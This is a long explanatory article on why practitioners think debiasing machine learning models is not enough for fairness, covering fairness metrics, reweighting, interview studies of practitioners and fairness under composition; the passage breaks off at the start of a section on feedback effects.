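# Why practitioners say debiasing algorithms is not enough for fairness, and what changing the wider system can do

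## What does it mean to debias an algorithm, and what surrounds the algorithm in a working product?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people unequally, and how to respond when they do. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program past cases with known outcomes, rather than rules written by hand, and the program fits a model, a mathematical function that predicts the outcomes of new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to find patients who need extra care, and courts in the United States to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The past cases reflect the habits and errors of the people who recorded them, and a model fitted to those cases can reproduce both.

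Debiasing an algorithm means changing its training data, training objective or outputs so that a chosen fairness metric improves. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats different groups. Research on algorithmic fairness grew quickly after 2016, when reporters at the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had put Black people in the high-risk class nearly twice as often as white people. Researchers have since produced many fairness metrics and even more techniques for improving them.

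Practitioners (anyone who builds, manages or runs a machine learning product, in any role) have told interviewers that they would often rather change something in the wider system around the model. That system includes data collection, other models, thresholds, the interface, staff, rules and the service that uses the model's output. To judge whether practitioners are right, readers need to know fairly exactly what debiasing does and where in a product it happens.

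### Measuring the difference between groups

Suppose a tax office uses a model to pick returns for audit. Take 100 returns from one group of taxpayers, 20 of which contain a serious error. A table of the model's output against the truth is a confusion matrix:

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound return | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

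The model flags 24% of the group. Demographic parity requires it to flag every group at the same rate. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be flagged, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged returns that were sound, here 8 out of 24, or a third. An honest taxpayer will care about the false positive rate, since it gives the chance of an undeserved audit, while an auditor opening a file will care more about the false discovery rate. The false negative rate is the share of faulty returns that the model misses, here 4 out of 20.

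In a second group, 40 of 100 returns might contain a serious error, a share statisticians call the base rate. If the model makes mistakes at the same rates as before, it catches 32 of the 40 faulty returns and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 sound ones. It flags 38 people in all, compared with 24 in the first group, so demographic parity no longer holds. The false discovery rate is 6 out of 38, or about 16%, which is about half the first group's rate.

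When base rates differ between groups and a model has the same error rates for each, the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly will differ between the groups. Making that share equal makes the error rates unequal, unless the model makes no mistakes.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the relation as an equation. Writing p for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and FDR for the false discovery rate, it comes to

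FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score with equal false discovery rates and equal false negative rates for both groups must have different false positive rates. In the data that ProPublica collected from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica criticized the COMPAS risk score because its error rates were unequal. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended it because its false discovery rates were roughly equal for the two groups at the usual cut-offs. Both sides calculated correctly, but given those rates of reoffending, no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both.

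A related theorem, from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), covers scores that give a probability. It involves three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should turn out positive in each group. The second is that people who turn out positive should have the same average score in every group, and the third is that the same should hold for people who turn out negative. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those situations nearly holds.

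Debiasing can still help, but somebody has to choose the metric, and mathematics alone can't determine which one to use. Chouldechova considered demographic parity well suited to hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. A false positive in a résumé screen wastes half an hour of an interviewer's time, while one in a bail decision can keep someone in jail.

### Before, during and after training

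Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, sorted 341 publications by when their methods intervene. They counted 123 publications with methods applied before training, 212 with methods applied during it and 56 with methods applied after it. Seventy publications combine more than one kind of method.

Debiasing methods applied before training change the data. Engineers can duplicate some records and drop others, switch the labels on selected cases, or give some records more weight. Deleting the column that records sex or ethnicity often fails because other columns contain the same information. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) used this deletion as a baseline and found that discrimination could remain.

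Methods that debias a model during training usually change its objective. Training normally reduces a penalty for wrong predictions, and a fairness method adds a second penalty that grows as the model's results differ more between groups. Prejudice Remover, one of 17 methods compared in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), works this way. Another approach, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives as its example of debiasing during training, adds a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's output. The first model is trained to make those predictions fail.

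After training, engineers can adjust the model's outputs without changing the model itself. They can set a separate cut-off for each group, or calculate how often to switch an output from yes to no so that the groups' error rates match. This suits an organisation that bought its model and cannot retrain it. But separate cut-offs require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, and that information may be unavailable or unlawful to use. Kamiran and Calders worked on the training data instead because they wanted methods that use the group only during training.

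### Reweighting, worked through

The best known of their methods is reweighting (they spell it "reweighing"). A record from a person in group *a* with label *y* gets the weight

w(a,y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a,y).

The top line is the share of records that would have this group and this label if the two were unrelated. The bottom line is the share that actually has them. Take 100 people in two groups of 50, with 30 positive labels in the first group and 10 in the second. Half of all the people belong to the first group and 40% of all the people are positive, so one would expect 20% to be first-group positives. In fact 30% are. The weight is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The other three follow in the same way:

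| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, positive | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| First group, negative | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Second group, positive | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Second group, negative | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

After weighting, each group has 20 positives and 30 negatives, and the total is still 100. When the program fits the model, an error on a second-group positive counts three times as much as an error on a first-group positive.

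That changes only the training signal. If a prejudiced manager assigned the original labels, they are still in the data. The score threshold for flagging someone stays the same, and so does what happens to people who are flagged. Kamiran and Calders also offered a blunter method, "massaging", which changes the labels themselves. It switches borderline cases to the favorable label in the disadvantaged group and to the unfavorable label in the other group until the gap between the groups closes. For these 100 people, that would take ten switches in each direction.

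Equal weighted counts in the training data do not guarantee equal predictions. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on simulated populations whose true outcomes they knew. They ran six set-ups 3,000 times each, with one group's size and base rate varying between set-ups. Where base rates differed, reweighting roughly halved the gap in how often the model flagged the two groups.

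The improvement made the model worse for the minority when that group, a fifth of the population, had the higher base rate. The share of the minority's true cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, as intended, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a team watching only that figure would not have noticed the change.

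The reweighting formula pulls each group's predicted risk toward the average for the whole population. That average depends mostly on the large group, so the small group's predicted risk changes more.

Ionescu and colleagues are careful about whether to call this harm. Their simulated labels were accurate, but real ones may not be. Doctors in the United States screen women from ethnic minorities for postpartum depression less often than they screen white women, so the records may undercount cases among minority women. A method that raises the predicted risk of a group with a falsely low base rate could be correcting an error. The same weights can do harm in one hospital and good in another, and an engineer can't tell which from the training data alone, so someone has to know how the labels were produced.

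### One decision from start to finish

Pretrial risk scores are a good example, and *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses them in its much-cited argument about where fairness is found. After police arrest someone, a judge must release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and has a computed risk score available when deciding.

The first decision came long before the arrest, when officials chose to predict who would fail to appear in court. Selbst and colleagues ask whether failure to appear is, in practice, a proxy for poverty. A county that had started by asking why people miss hearings might have spent the money on transport instead of a model.

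The next step was data collection. Only people whom earlier judges released could miss a hearing, so the records contain no outcomes for those who stayed in jail. The label "failed to appear" is also imprecise because it covers both a defendant who fled the state and one whose bus did not come. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls the first problem representation bias, which arises when developers define and sample the population they learn from. It calls the second measurement bias, which arises when they choose a label that is only a proxy for what they want to know.

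Engineers fit the model, and someone picks the thresholds that divide its scores into low, medium and high. An interface shows the judge the result, perhaps as a number or as a coloured band with a recommendation. The judge then makes the decision. Some judges defer to the score, some ignore it, and some depart from it more readily for one kind of defendant than for another. A vendor might promise that at given thresholds the racial gap in treatment will stay below some percentage. Selbst and colleagues point out that this promise depends on the judge following the recommendation. If the judge follows it only some of the time, the gap that defendants experience may be quite different, and if the departures are themselves biased, the promise may be meaningless.

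The same score can lead to decisions with opposite consequences. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts use one risk instrument to support efforts at reducing risk, so a high score may bring something more like a benefit than a penalty. A false positive then results in unneeded help rather than the jail time it would bring in a bail hearing, even though the error rate could be the same in both cases.

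Finally, the outcome of this case feeds back into the records that train the next model, unless the defendant was in jail and there is no outcome to record. People also adjust to the scores. A judge who has seen them every day for a year may use them differently from one who started using them last week, and a court may come to give dangerousness more weight than rehabilitation because dangerousness is easier to measure.

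Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that such a chain can cause. Allocative harm comes from withholding a resource or opportunity from a group, while representational harm comes from depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way or leaving it out. Amazon's software for reviewing job applications caused allocative harm when it marked down résumés that included the word "women". Google Photos caused representational harm in 2015, when it labelled a photograph of a Black couple as gorillas. Most fairness metrics suit allocative harm because they count who gets what, but they measure representational harm poorly. If Google Photos had mislabelled white couples just as often, it would have scored perfectly on such a metric, but the label would have been just as insulting to the Black couple.

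Selbst and colleagues conclude from the courtroom case that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that ascribing them to a technical tool inside such a system is a category error. The practical point seems right, because a guarantee about a model's outputs doesn't extend to who goes to jail. But calling it a category error claims more than the argument needs, since one can say that a model's uneven errors cause unfair detentions without calling the model itself fair or unfair. The argument also shows only what can go wrong, and evidence is needed to establish how often it does and how badly.

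Later writers have mostly extended the argument. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) places a model inside operational, organisational and institutional layers. It argues that a public service with a fair algorithm still needs a workable procedure for staff, a channel for complaints, and a law that someone enforces. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, warns that social remedies can also ignore the technology. For instance, a law against collecting data on ethnicity disables methods that need such data to detect discrimination. Software engineering has only partly adopted this wider view. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) found that all 45 of the software engineering literature reviews it examined defined fairness by how a system distributes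 its results, and fewer than half also considered how it reaches its decisions.

System-level design means reducing unfairness by changing the system around the model, not only the model itself.

| Stage | Debiasing | System-level design |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | None | Predict something else, or build no model |
| Data collection | Reweight or resample existing records | Gather records on people the old data missed |
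| Labels | Switch selected labels to close a gap | Change what the label measures |
| Model | Add a fairness penalty to training | Send some kinds of case straight to a person |
| Threshold | Set a cut-off for each group to equalise a metric | Move the cut-off for everyone because a mistake costs too much |
| Interface | None | Show the score differently, or later, or not at all |
| Human decision | None | Change who decides, and under what rules |
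| Consequence | None | Offer help where the service used to impose a penalty |
| Feedback | Retrain when the gap returns | Let people appeal, and record the outcomes |

The rows for data, labels and threshold show that the border between debiasing and system-level design is blurred. Collecting new records from a neglected district could reasonably be described as either, because it changes both the training data and how an institution works. From here on, debiasing means work on an existing training set, the training objective or the outputs to improve a chosen fairness metric. Changing how people gather records, or what a label stands for, counts as system-level design, even though the team will then have to retrain the model. This choice affects the argument about practitioners because a better label can remove a great deal of unfairness, and whichever approach gets the credit will look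 much stronger.

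## What did practitioners say when researchers interviewed them?

The practitioners' case comes mostly from interviews. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) present it most fully in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then analysed 267 responses to an anonymous survey. The interviewees' products included image captioners, translation systems, chatbots, search engines and tutoring software. Nineteen of the 35 worked on computer vision or language. The paper's list of interviewees' areas doesn't include lending, welfare or the courts, although research on debiasing had relied heavily on court examples such as COMPAS.

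Holstein and colleagues began with six half-hour conversations with product managers to get a broad sense of the problems. They then held 29 longer interviews, which followed a product's development from collecting data to repairing faults. At each stage, the interviewer asked about a time when the team had found a fairness problem and how they had decided what to do about it. The interviewer then asked the interviewee to imagine returning to that moment with a magical oracle that could answer any question. People who are asked which tools they need may name only those they think somebody could build, and the oracle was a way to avoid this. Finally, the interviewer asked how the team currently tried to answer the question they would have put to the oracle.

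Two practitioners asked the oracle for help finding examples rather than for ways to adjust a model. An engineer working on automated essay scoring wanted to know where to find high-scoring essays by African American students. Such essays were rare in the data, and the team didn't want to pay people to score every essay to find a few. A manager on a translation product wanted a hundred more examples of a given failure, so that colleagues would accept that it was real.

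### More data came first

Most interviewees said their teams saw data collection, rather than model development, as the most important place to step in. The survey points the same way, though the relevant answers come from far fewer than 267 people. Respondents saw questions about fixing fairness problems only if their team had found one. Multiplying out the published percentages gives rough head counts:

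| Survey answer | Share | Of whom | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team has some control over data collection | 65% | All 267 | 174 |
| Team considers fairness at that stage | 58% | Those 174 | 101 |
| Team has found a fairness problem | 49% | The 63% who got the question | 82 |
| Team has tried to fix one | 21% | All 267 | 56 |
| Team collected more training data as a fix | 73% | Those 56 | 41 |
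| Team tried a fail-soft strategy | 40% | Unclear | 22 or 107 |

Fail-soft design, in the last row, means designing a product so that its worst likely error does little harm. Holstein and colleagues report that 40% of survey respondents had teams that used it against fairness problems, but they don't specify whether that means all 267 respondents or the 56 whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. They more likely meant the 56, which makes it about 22 people, because 40% of 267 is about 107, nearly twice the number whose teams had tried to fix any fairness problem. The paper has no survey figure for any other change to a product's design.

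More data was the usual remedy, and product changes were noticeably less common. Gathering new records counts here as system-level design, but its purpose is still to train a better model. The survey therefore does not support the claim that practitioners would rather change the interface or the service.

Interviewees also disagreed about when to collect more data. A product manager on one image-captioning team said it was their default first step. A developer on a different captioning team said it was usually a last resort, because of the cost. Teams often had to guess how much data they needed, and one developer complained that it could take two weeks to learn that the guess was wrong.

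The same developer described customers complaining that the captioner recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. The team could not easily fix this by adding pictures, because nobody on it knew what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like or could tell whether a new picture showed the right person. An engineer in gesture recognition wasn't sure it was ethical for a company to single people out by their personal traits to collect data from them, even if the product would then work better for them.

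### The nurse label and the "CEO" search

Holstein and colleagues report that interviewees stressed that many fairness issues "may be most effectively addressed through changes to the broader system design". They don't say how many of the 35 practitioners held this view.

The main example is an image captioner that kept labelling female doctors as nurses. One team member said a carefully built test set had exposed the fault, which the team traced to an imbalance in the training data. According to another member, the team responded by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" in the captioner's output with "healthcare professional". The standard fix would have been to retrain the captioner with more pictures of female doctors, or with more weight on the ones they had.

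The mistake came from the data, but the team fixed it by changing the vocabulary. The new label makes the mistake impossible, whereas more pictures might only have made it rarer. But it also makes the captions less informative, for male nurses and female doctors alike, and doesn't change whatever else the model had learned about women and work. The team considered the matter resolved, though Holstein and colleagues don't say whether the people who read the captions agreed.

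In the other case, which went worse, a search engine returned mostly pictures of white men for the word "CEO", and the team experimented with ways to address this. In user studies, many people were uncomfortable with the idea of the company "manipulating" results and thought it unethical. They saw image search as an objective window on society. The product manager thought there was a strong argument for showing as many kinds of images as possible, so that everyone would find something.

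Reordering the results to even out who appeared in them would count as debiasing. It could have improved a measure of representation while users came to trust the product less, which supports the practitioners' point that a team can't settle what is fair by looking at the model alone. But this case doesn't show that a redesign would have gone better. Users objected to the company influencing the results, and they might have objected just as much to a new interface that did the same thing.

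Other interviewees described ways of thinking more than particular fixes. A technical manager working on adaptive learning software said the team judged fairness by the software's real effects on students, and compared this to a drug trial, where one expects an intervention to affect different groups differently. A team working on a tutoring product decided how the software would act on a prediction, such as which message to send a student, by imagining what would happen if the prediction were wrong in either direction.

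Some interviewees had seen both kinds of fix cause problems. One developer had seen changes to data or models improve fairness metrics but leave some users with a product they found worse for their purposes. Several teams preferred small patches around the model, such as blocking certain outputs, because they feared side effects from larger changes, but the blocking sometimes harmed particular groups of users.

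### Debiasing without the group labels

Many of the interviewees' teams also looked beyond debiasing because they didn't know each person's group, which reweighting and separate cut-offs both require. They had this information only for a region or a whole school, or didn't have it at all. School districts in the United States typically prohibit companies from collecting it about individual pupils.

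A data scientist in automated hiring said their team had built a tool for detecting bias, called the SETHtimator, which guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. It was buggy, and the team decided against using it, partly because they would have had to check the tool itself for bias.

The available metrics were also poorly suited to people working on search, captions or chatbots, who often dealt with representational harm. A team could search the research literature and find no metric it could compute.

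A practitioner who says that debiasing doesn't solve their problem may mean that they applied it properly and the unfairness remained, or that they never had the data to apply it. Only the first counts directly against debiasing as a method, and the interviews contain much more of the second. Still, debiasing isn't enough for a team that can't use it, even if it might work elsewhere.

### Government models

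In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) had asked similar questions about systems with higher stakes. In late 2016 they interviewed 27 people who built, bought or managed models for public bodies in five OECD countries outside the United States. The models were used in areas including tax, policing, prisons and child protection.

These officials saw the input data as the main place to control discrimination, and sometimes the only one. A modeller at a tax agency kept an informal list of variables to leave out, including age and location, though the law permitted the use of both. A modeller at a justice ministry left out race, even after a senior academic asked why anyone would drop something so predictive. The modeller had a good reason, which was that the ministry could measure convictions but not offences. If the courts convict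 some groups more readily, a model trained on convictions will learn that disparity. But leaving out race doesn't remove the problem the modeller identified, and deleting a variable is one of the weaker forms of debiasing.

When they were not discussing discrimination, the same officials described many repairs outside the model. In one national policing project, intelligence officers corrected the computer's crime maps using information the model lacked, for instance that the local authority had just changed all the locks in a building. In another force, a modeller was trying to predict human trafficking, but the model predicted it only at car washes, because officers had investigated car washes after a tip. Equalising error rates between demographic groups would not fix that fault, because it began with where the police had chosen to look.

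These arrangements were fragile because the working practice was harder to copy than the software. One developer said that when a new precinct adopted the mapping software, the person checking the maps was sometimes not qualified to do it. The organisations believed these social solutions were effective, but Veale and colleagues admit that nobody had shown this mathematically. They conclude that statistical and social safeguards probably depend on each other, not that the social ones are better.

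### Whose errors get counted

Before a team can debias a system, someone has to choose which groups to compare and what to measure. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied how teams make these choices, working with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They first interviewed each team. Seven of the teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each demographic group.

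Practitioners found it hard to choose a measure. A team working on text prediction normally tracked how often people accepted its suggestions, but its product manager didn't think this showed whether the suggestions were good for those people. When another team was building a fraud detector for money transfers, the fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side didn't want to flag nearly every client. The argument "came close to becoming a literal fight", and one team member said they eventually gave in to the commercial view. The people whose transfers the model might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

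Every team listed more groups than it could test, so it had to rank them. Some wanted to start with the groups facing the most severe harm, but few had a way to ask those groups about it, so they guessed. Three of the seven workshop teams considered starting with whatever would be easiest to fix. One participant gave British English as an example of a quick fix, but Madaio and colleagues point out that British English speakers are unlikely to be the people a text predictor serves worst. Other teams considered which failure would look worst in a headline, or which markets brought in the most money. Several considered getting test data from their own employees, though one of these teams noticed that employees type and talk like the people building the system.

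A team could follow this process carefully and close the gap it measured without helping the worst-served users. Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent a population with real disparities.

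These findings are relevant to the practitioners' claim, since they show that decisions well outside the model, about customers, markets and publicity, determine what debiasing will target. They don't show which repair works best, because the workshops did not go beyond measurement.

### What later interviews add

For *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. All of them built recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products to show someone. The interviews took place in 2022, so they can't show what those companies do now.

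All the interviewees' companies had a fairness team by then, though its name varied. Several interviewees also used published checklists, which people in the 2019 study had wished for. But the fairness team usually gave its feedback after the model had gone into online testing, and most of the engineers said they could choose whether to act on it. Nine of the 11 spent about 5% of their working time on debiasing, or two hours in a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10%. They disagreed about whether this was enough. Two thought they should spend much more. Seven said more time would help but were neutral about spending it, and one of the seven said the harm done by their former platform wasn't so bad.

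Academic metrics still fitted poorly. Most are designed for a handful of groups, but a recommender system may have thousands, many with very little data. Seven interviewees said they had no access to sensitive information such as race and gender. They made up their own measures, often more than five for a single project, and one admitted that most of these were based on intuition. When they found a problem, they might go back and transform the input features or ask for more of them. They mostly improvised changes to the model and its data, and described few of the product redesigns that Holstein and colleagues had heard about.

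Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) recruited more broadly for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. They interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, and left the word "fairness" out of their invitations to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. One participant said it was the first time they had heard of fairness, and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%.

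When asked what fairness meant, 12 of the 26 participants talked about the quality and balance of data, 10 about the model's behaviour and four about ethical responsibility, with some giving more than one answer. Half gave examples of fairness problems with data. One participant in Ecuador had worked with a face dataset from the United States that didn't match the local Black population, and the model kept making mistakes on Black people's faces. The usual remedies were balancing, cleaning and adding to the data. Another participant had removed sensitive attributes such as gender and city, and reported that the model became fairer. When Boufaied and colleagues asked about techniques for promoting fairness, everyone from the thirteenth participant onward said, in one way or another, that they had no formal technique.

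When participants didn't know what fairness meant, the interviewers gave them a definition based on discrimination against groups, with an example, and the answers then improved. Some of the understanding of fairness in the transcripts therefore came from the interviewers.

These studies sampled different people doing different jobs, so comparing them by date can't reliably show a trend. It is safer to conclude that practitioners emphasized data in every group that researchers have asked about remedies, including one recruited without any mention of fairness. They emphasized redesigning the product much less consistently.

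Most of these interviews also predate the boom in products built on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build such products for health care, legal services, education and other sectors. It studied how teams evaluate these products in general, rather than fairness, but it describes the familiar difficulty of judging qualities that depend on context and are often hard to define.

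One participant in the study by Boufaied and colleagues was on a team that tested a chatbot for fairness by giving it the same query in test cases for Christian and Muslim users and checking that the results were equal. The team also reworded its queries many times to find versions that made the chatbot's responses less sensitive to personal attributes. None of this changes the model's training. A company that rents its model from another company can't reweight the training data, so it may only be able to change the prompts, filters and design of the product. If so, many teams would have to work on the wider system, as the practitioners already prefer to do. This is a guess, and checking it would take fairness interviews with many more of these teams.

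### How far to trust the interviews

Holstein and colleagues found some interviewees by searching the news for products that journalists had criticized as biased and contacting the teams behind them. They found others through their own contacts, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on (snowball sampling). They acknowledge that this may have produced an unusually motivated group.

The survey spread through contacts and online forums, which probably drew in people interested in fairness. This makes the evidence stronger for some findings. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all", and the industry as a whole is unlikely to be doing better.

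This weakens the evidence for the finding about design. A team that has been in the newspapers over an insulting caption has a strong reason to remove it quickly, and changing a label does that. But a bank with a skewed loan model can't replace "approve" and "refuse" with a vaguer word that covers both.

The findings are also limited by what people were willing to say. Many of those invited to the 2019 study declined because they feared that their company's name would leak to the press or that they would reveal trade secrets. Those who agreed could review their quotations before publication. Veale and colleagues took notes by hand because public bodies often forbid recording. Yan and colleagues told interviewees to leave out anything confidential, and they warn that people may have described the situation more positively or more critically than it was. Under these conditions, interviewees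 probably said more about fixes that worked than about fixes that embarrassed someone.

The survey also has a weakness. Respondents rated how useful various kinds of support would be, and in all fourteen cases for which the paper gives a figure, between 52% and 71% of those answering chose "very" useful or better. These ratings are so similar that it is hard to tell which kinds of support people need most.

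Five people wrote the 2019 study. Four worked at Microsoft Research, and the fifth began the project as an intern there. Two of them, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, also co-wrote the study by Madaio and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent. A company that sells machine learning products has some interest in hearing that unfairness calls for better product design, rather than that it is a reason not to sell the product. The affiliation probably mattered less than how participants were recruited. Veale and colleagues and Yan and colleagues worked at universities, and they heard much the same about data and about academic methods that don't fit. But their studies don't provide independent support for the more specific claim that redesigning a product works best.

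The most serious gap in these studies is that none measured results. They didn't count harms before and after a fix, or compare debiasing with redesign on the same product. The only evidence that the captioner's new label worked is that the team that chose it said so.

Defenders of this research can fairly reply that it was never meant to estimate effects. The subtitle of the 2019 paper is a question about what industry practitioners need, and the paper was meant to point researchers toward neglected problems. Veale and colleagues deliberately sampled for variety because they thought aiming for representative data might limit the inquiry too early. A few dozen conversations are a sensible way to find out that teams lack demographic data or can't use the published metrics, and no experiment would have uncovered the car wash example.

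The reply is right, and it also limits what anyone can cite these studies for. A few well-described cases are enough to show that debiasing alone is sometimes insufficient. The interviews include a developer whose fairness numbers improved while some users got a worse product, and a police model that learned where officers had been looking. But the claim that redesign addresses problems "most effectively" compares two remedies, so someone would have to try both and measure what happens to the people affected.

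## Why can a model that passes a fairness test still produce unfair results in use?

Holstein and colleagues interviewed a developer whose fairness metrics had improved while some users found the product worse. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A fairness test usually covers one model on a fixed set of cases. In use, the product combines that model's output with other models' output, its decisions change the people it will later score again, and customers use it for tasks that nobody tested.

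### Fair parts, unfair whole

Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who pass two tests. Each test passes half of group A and half of group B, so each satisfies demographic parity. In group A, the same people pass both tests. In group B, the results are independent, so only half of those who pass one test also pass the other. Out of 100 applicants from each group, 50 from group A get an interview, but only 25 from group B do.

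Examining the tests one at a time would not reveal this gap, because it depends on how many people in each group pass both. If each test passes half of a group, anywhere from none to half of the group could pass both. The overlap might be large in group A because, for example, both tests cover material from a course that half of group A took.

Small gaps also multiply across the stages of a process. Suppose hiring has three stages, and each one passes 50% of the group A applicants who reach it and 45% of the group B applicants. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 0.9 at every stage. Of 1,000 applicants from each group, 125 from group A and 91 from group B get a job, a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. A US federal rule of thumb (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The whole process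 falls below that threshold even though each stage meets it, so if three vendors supplied one stage each, all three could truthfully say that their product had passed.

Under the US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer looks at the "bottom line" of the total selection process and examines the separate components if the total shows an adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, is close to withdrawing these guidelines, and its proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

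Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, worked out the general theory. They mostly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of being selected. If D(u,v) measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much two people differ for that task, and p stands for each person's chance of selection, the condition is

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u,v).

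Two equally qualified people, for whom D is zero, must have equal chances.

Dwork and Ilvento give the example of an employer and a grocery service competing for the only advertising space on a web page. Two people are equally qualified for the job, and the employer treats them fairly by bidding for each with a probability of 0.5. The grocery service bids for one of them, a new parent, with a probability of 0.8, and for the other with a probability of 0.2. When both advertisers bid, the grocery service pays more and wins. The parent therefore sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, while the other person sees it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That is a fourfold difference, even though the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for settling ties can rule out such failures.

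They also offer a remedy that leaves both advertisers' models unchanged. The platform picks one advertiser at random for each visitor, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. If the platform picks each advertiser half the time, each person has a 25% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But the space stays empty more often. In this example, the share of visits with an advertisement falls from three-quarters to half, so the platform makes a third fewer sales.

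The employer might try debiasing instead. If it noticed that women see its advertisement less often than men, it could bid more for women in general. This would close the gap by reaching more women without children, but mothers would still miss the advertisement because the grocery service would outbid the employer for them. The employer couldn't easily discover this, because parental status is unlikely to be in its data and may be illegal to collect.

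A group metric can also show a disparity that is hard to interpret. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of getting into each of two colleges, while half of group A is certain to get into each and the other half has a 50% chance. Each college admits 75% of both groups. The chance of getting into at least one college is 93.75% in group B and averages 87.5% in group A. The combined result doesn't satisfy demographic parity, even though the largest gap between any two people's chances has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25. Somebody has to decide whether fairness concerns a place at a particular college or at any college. Dwork and Ilvento add that a place may mean little to a student who doesn't also get enough financial aid.

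Two unfair tests can combine to make a fair process. Suppose one test passes 80% of group A and 40% of group B, another passes 40% of group A and 80% of group B, and the results are independent. Then 32% of each group passes both. If an engineer fixes only the first test, so that it passes 60% of each group, the share passing both becomes 24% for group A and 48% for group B. Testing the parts alone therefore can't show whether a system is fair.

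### Composition in a working recommender

These examples show what can happen, but not how much it matters in practice. In *Practical Compositional Fairness* (2019), Wang, Thain and colleagues at Google studied a large recommender system in use. The system multiplied the scores of three models, one predicting whether a user would click on an item and two predicting whether the user would be satisfied with it.

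Researchers took pairs of items from two groups, where the user had clicked on one item and not the other, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 59% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 74% when it came from the other, a gap of about 15 percentage points. They then simulated corrections by altering the scores in recorded data. Correcting one of the system's three models left a gap of 7 to 13 points, depending on the model and the method, while correcting all three left about 2 points. When they retrained the real models with a fairness penalty, penalising one model left a gap of 7 to 9 points, and penalising all three left 1.3 points.

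This is good evidence for debiasing. The engineers removed most of the gap in the final ranking by correcting each model separately, without redesigning anything. But the result also depended on the fact that most of the models' scores in this product rose and fell together. Wang and colleagues created a second, artificial data set in which two scores moved in opposite directions for one group. Correcting both scores reduced the gap in how prominently the groups appeared only from 0.54 to 0.25. With a lighter correction, fixing one of the scores left a gap of 0.15, while fixing both left a gap of 0.39. A team that tested only the individual models would have counted both corrections as successes, and would have missed that the second one widened the gap in the final ranking.

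Closing the gap between groups can also make a model less accurate for one of them. In one simulated correction, accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 59% to 68%, while accuracy for the other fell from 74% to 65%. Another method raised the first group's accuracy to 76% and left the other's unchanged. Wang and colleagues don't name the product or the groups, and they measured the ranking rather than its effects on the people whose items it ranked.

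### When the decision changes the person

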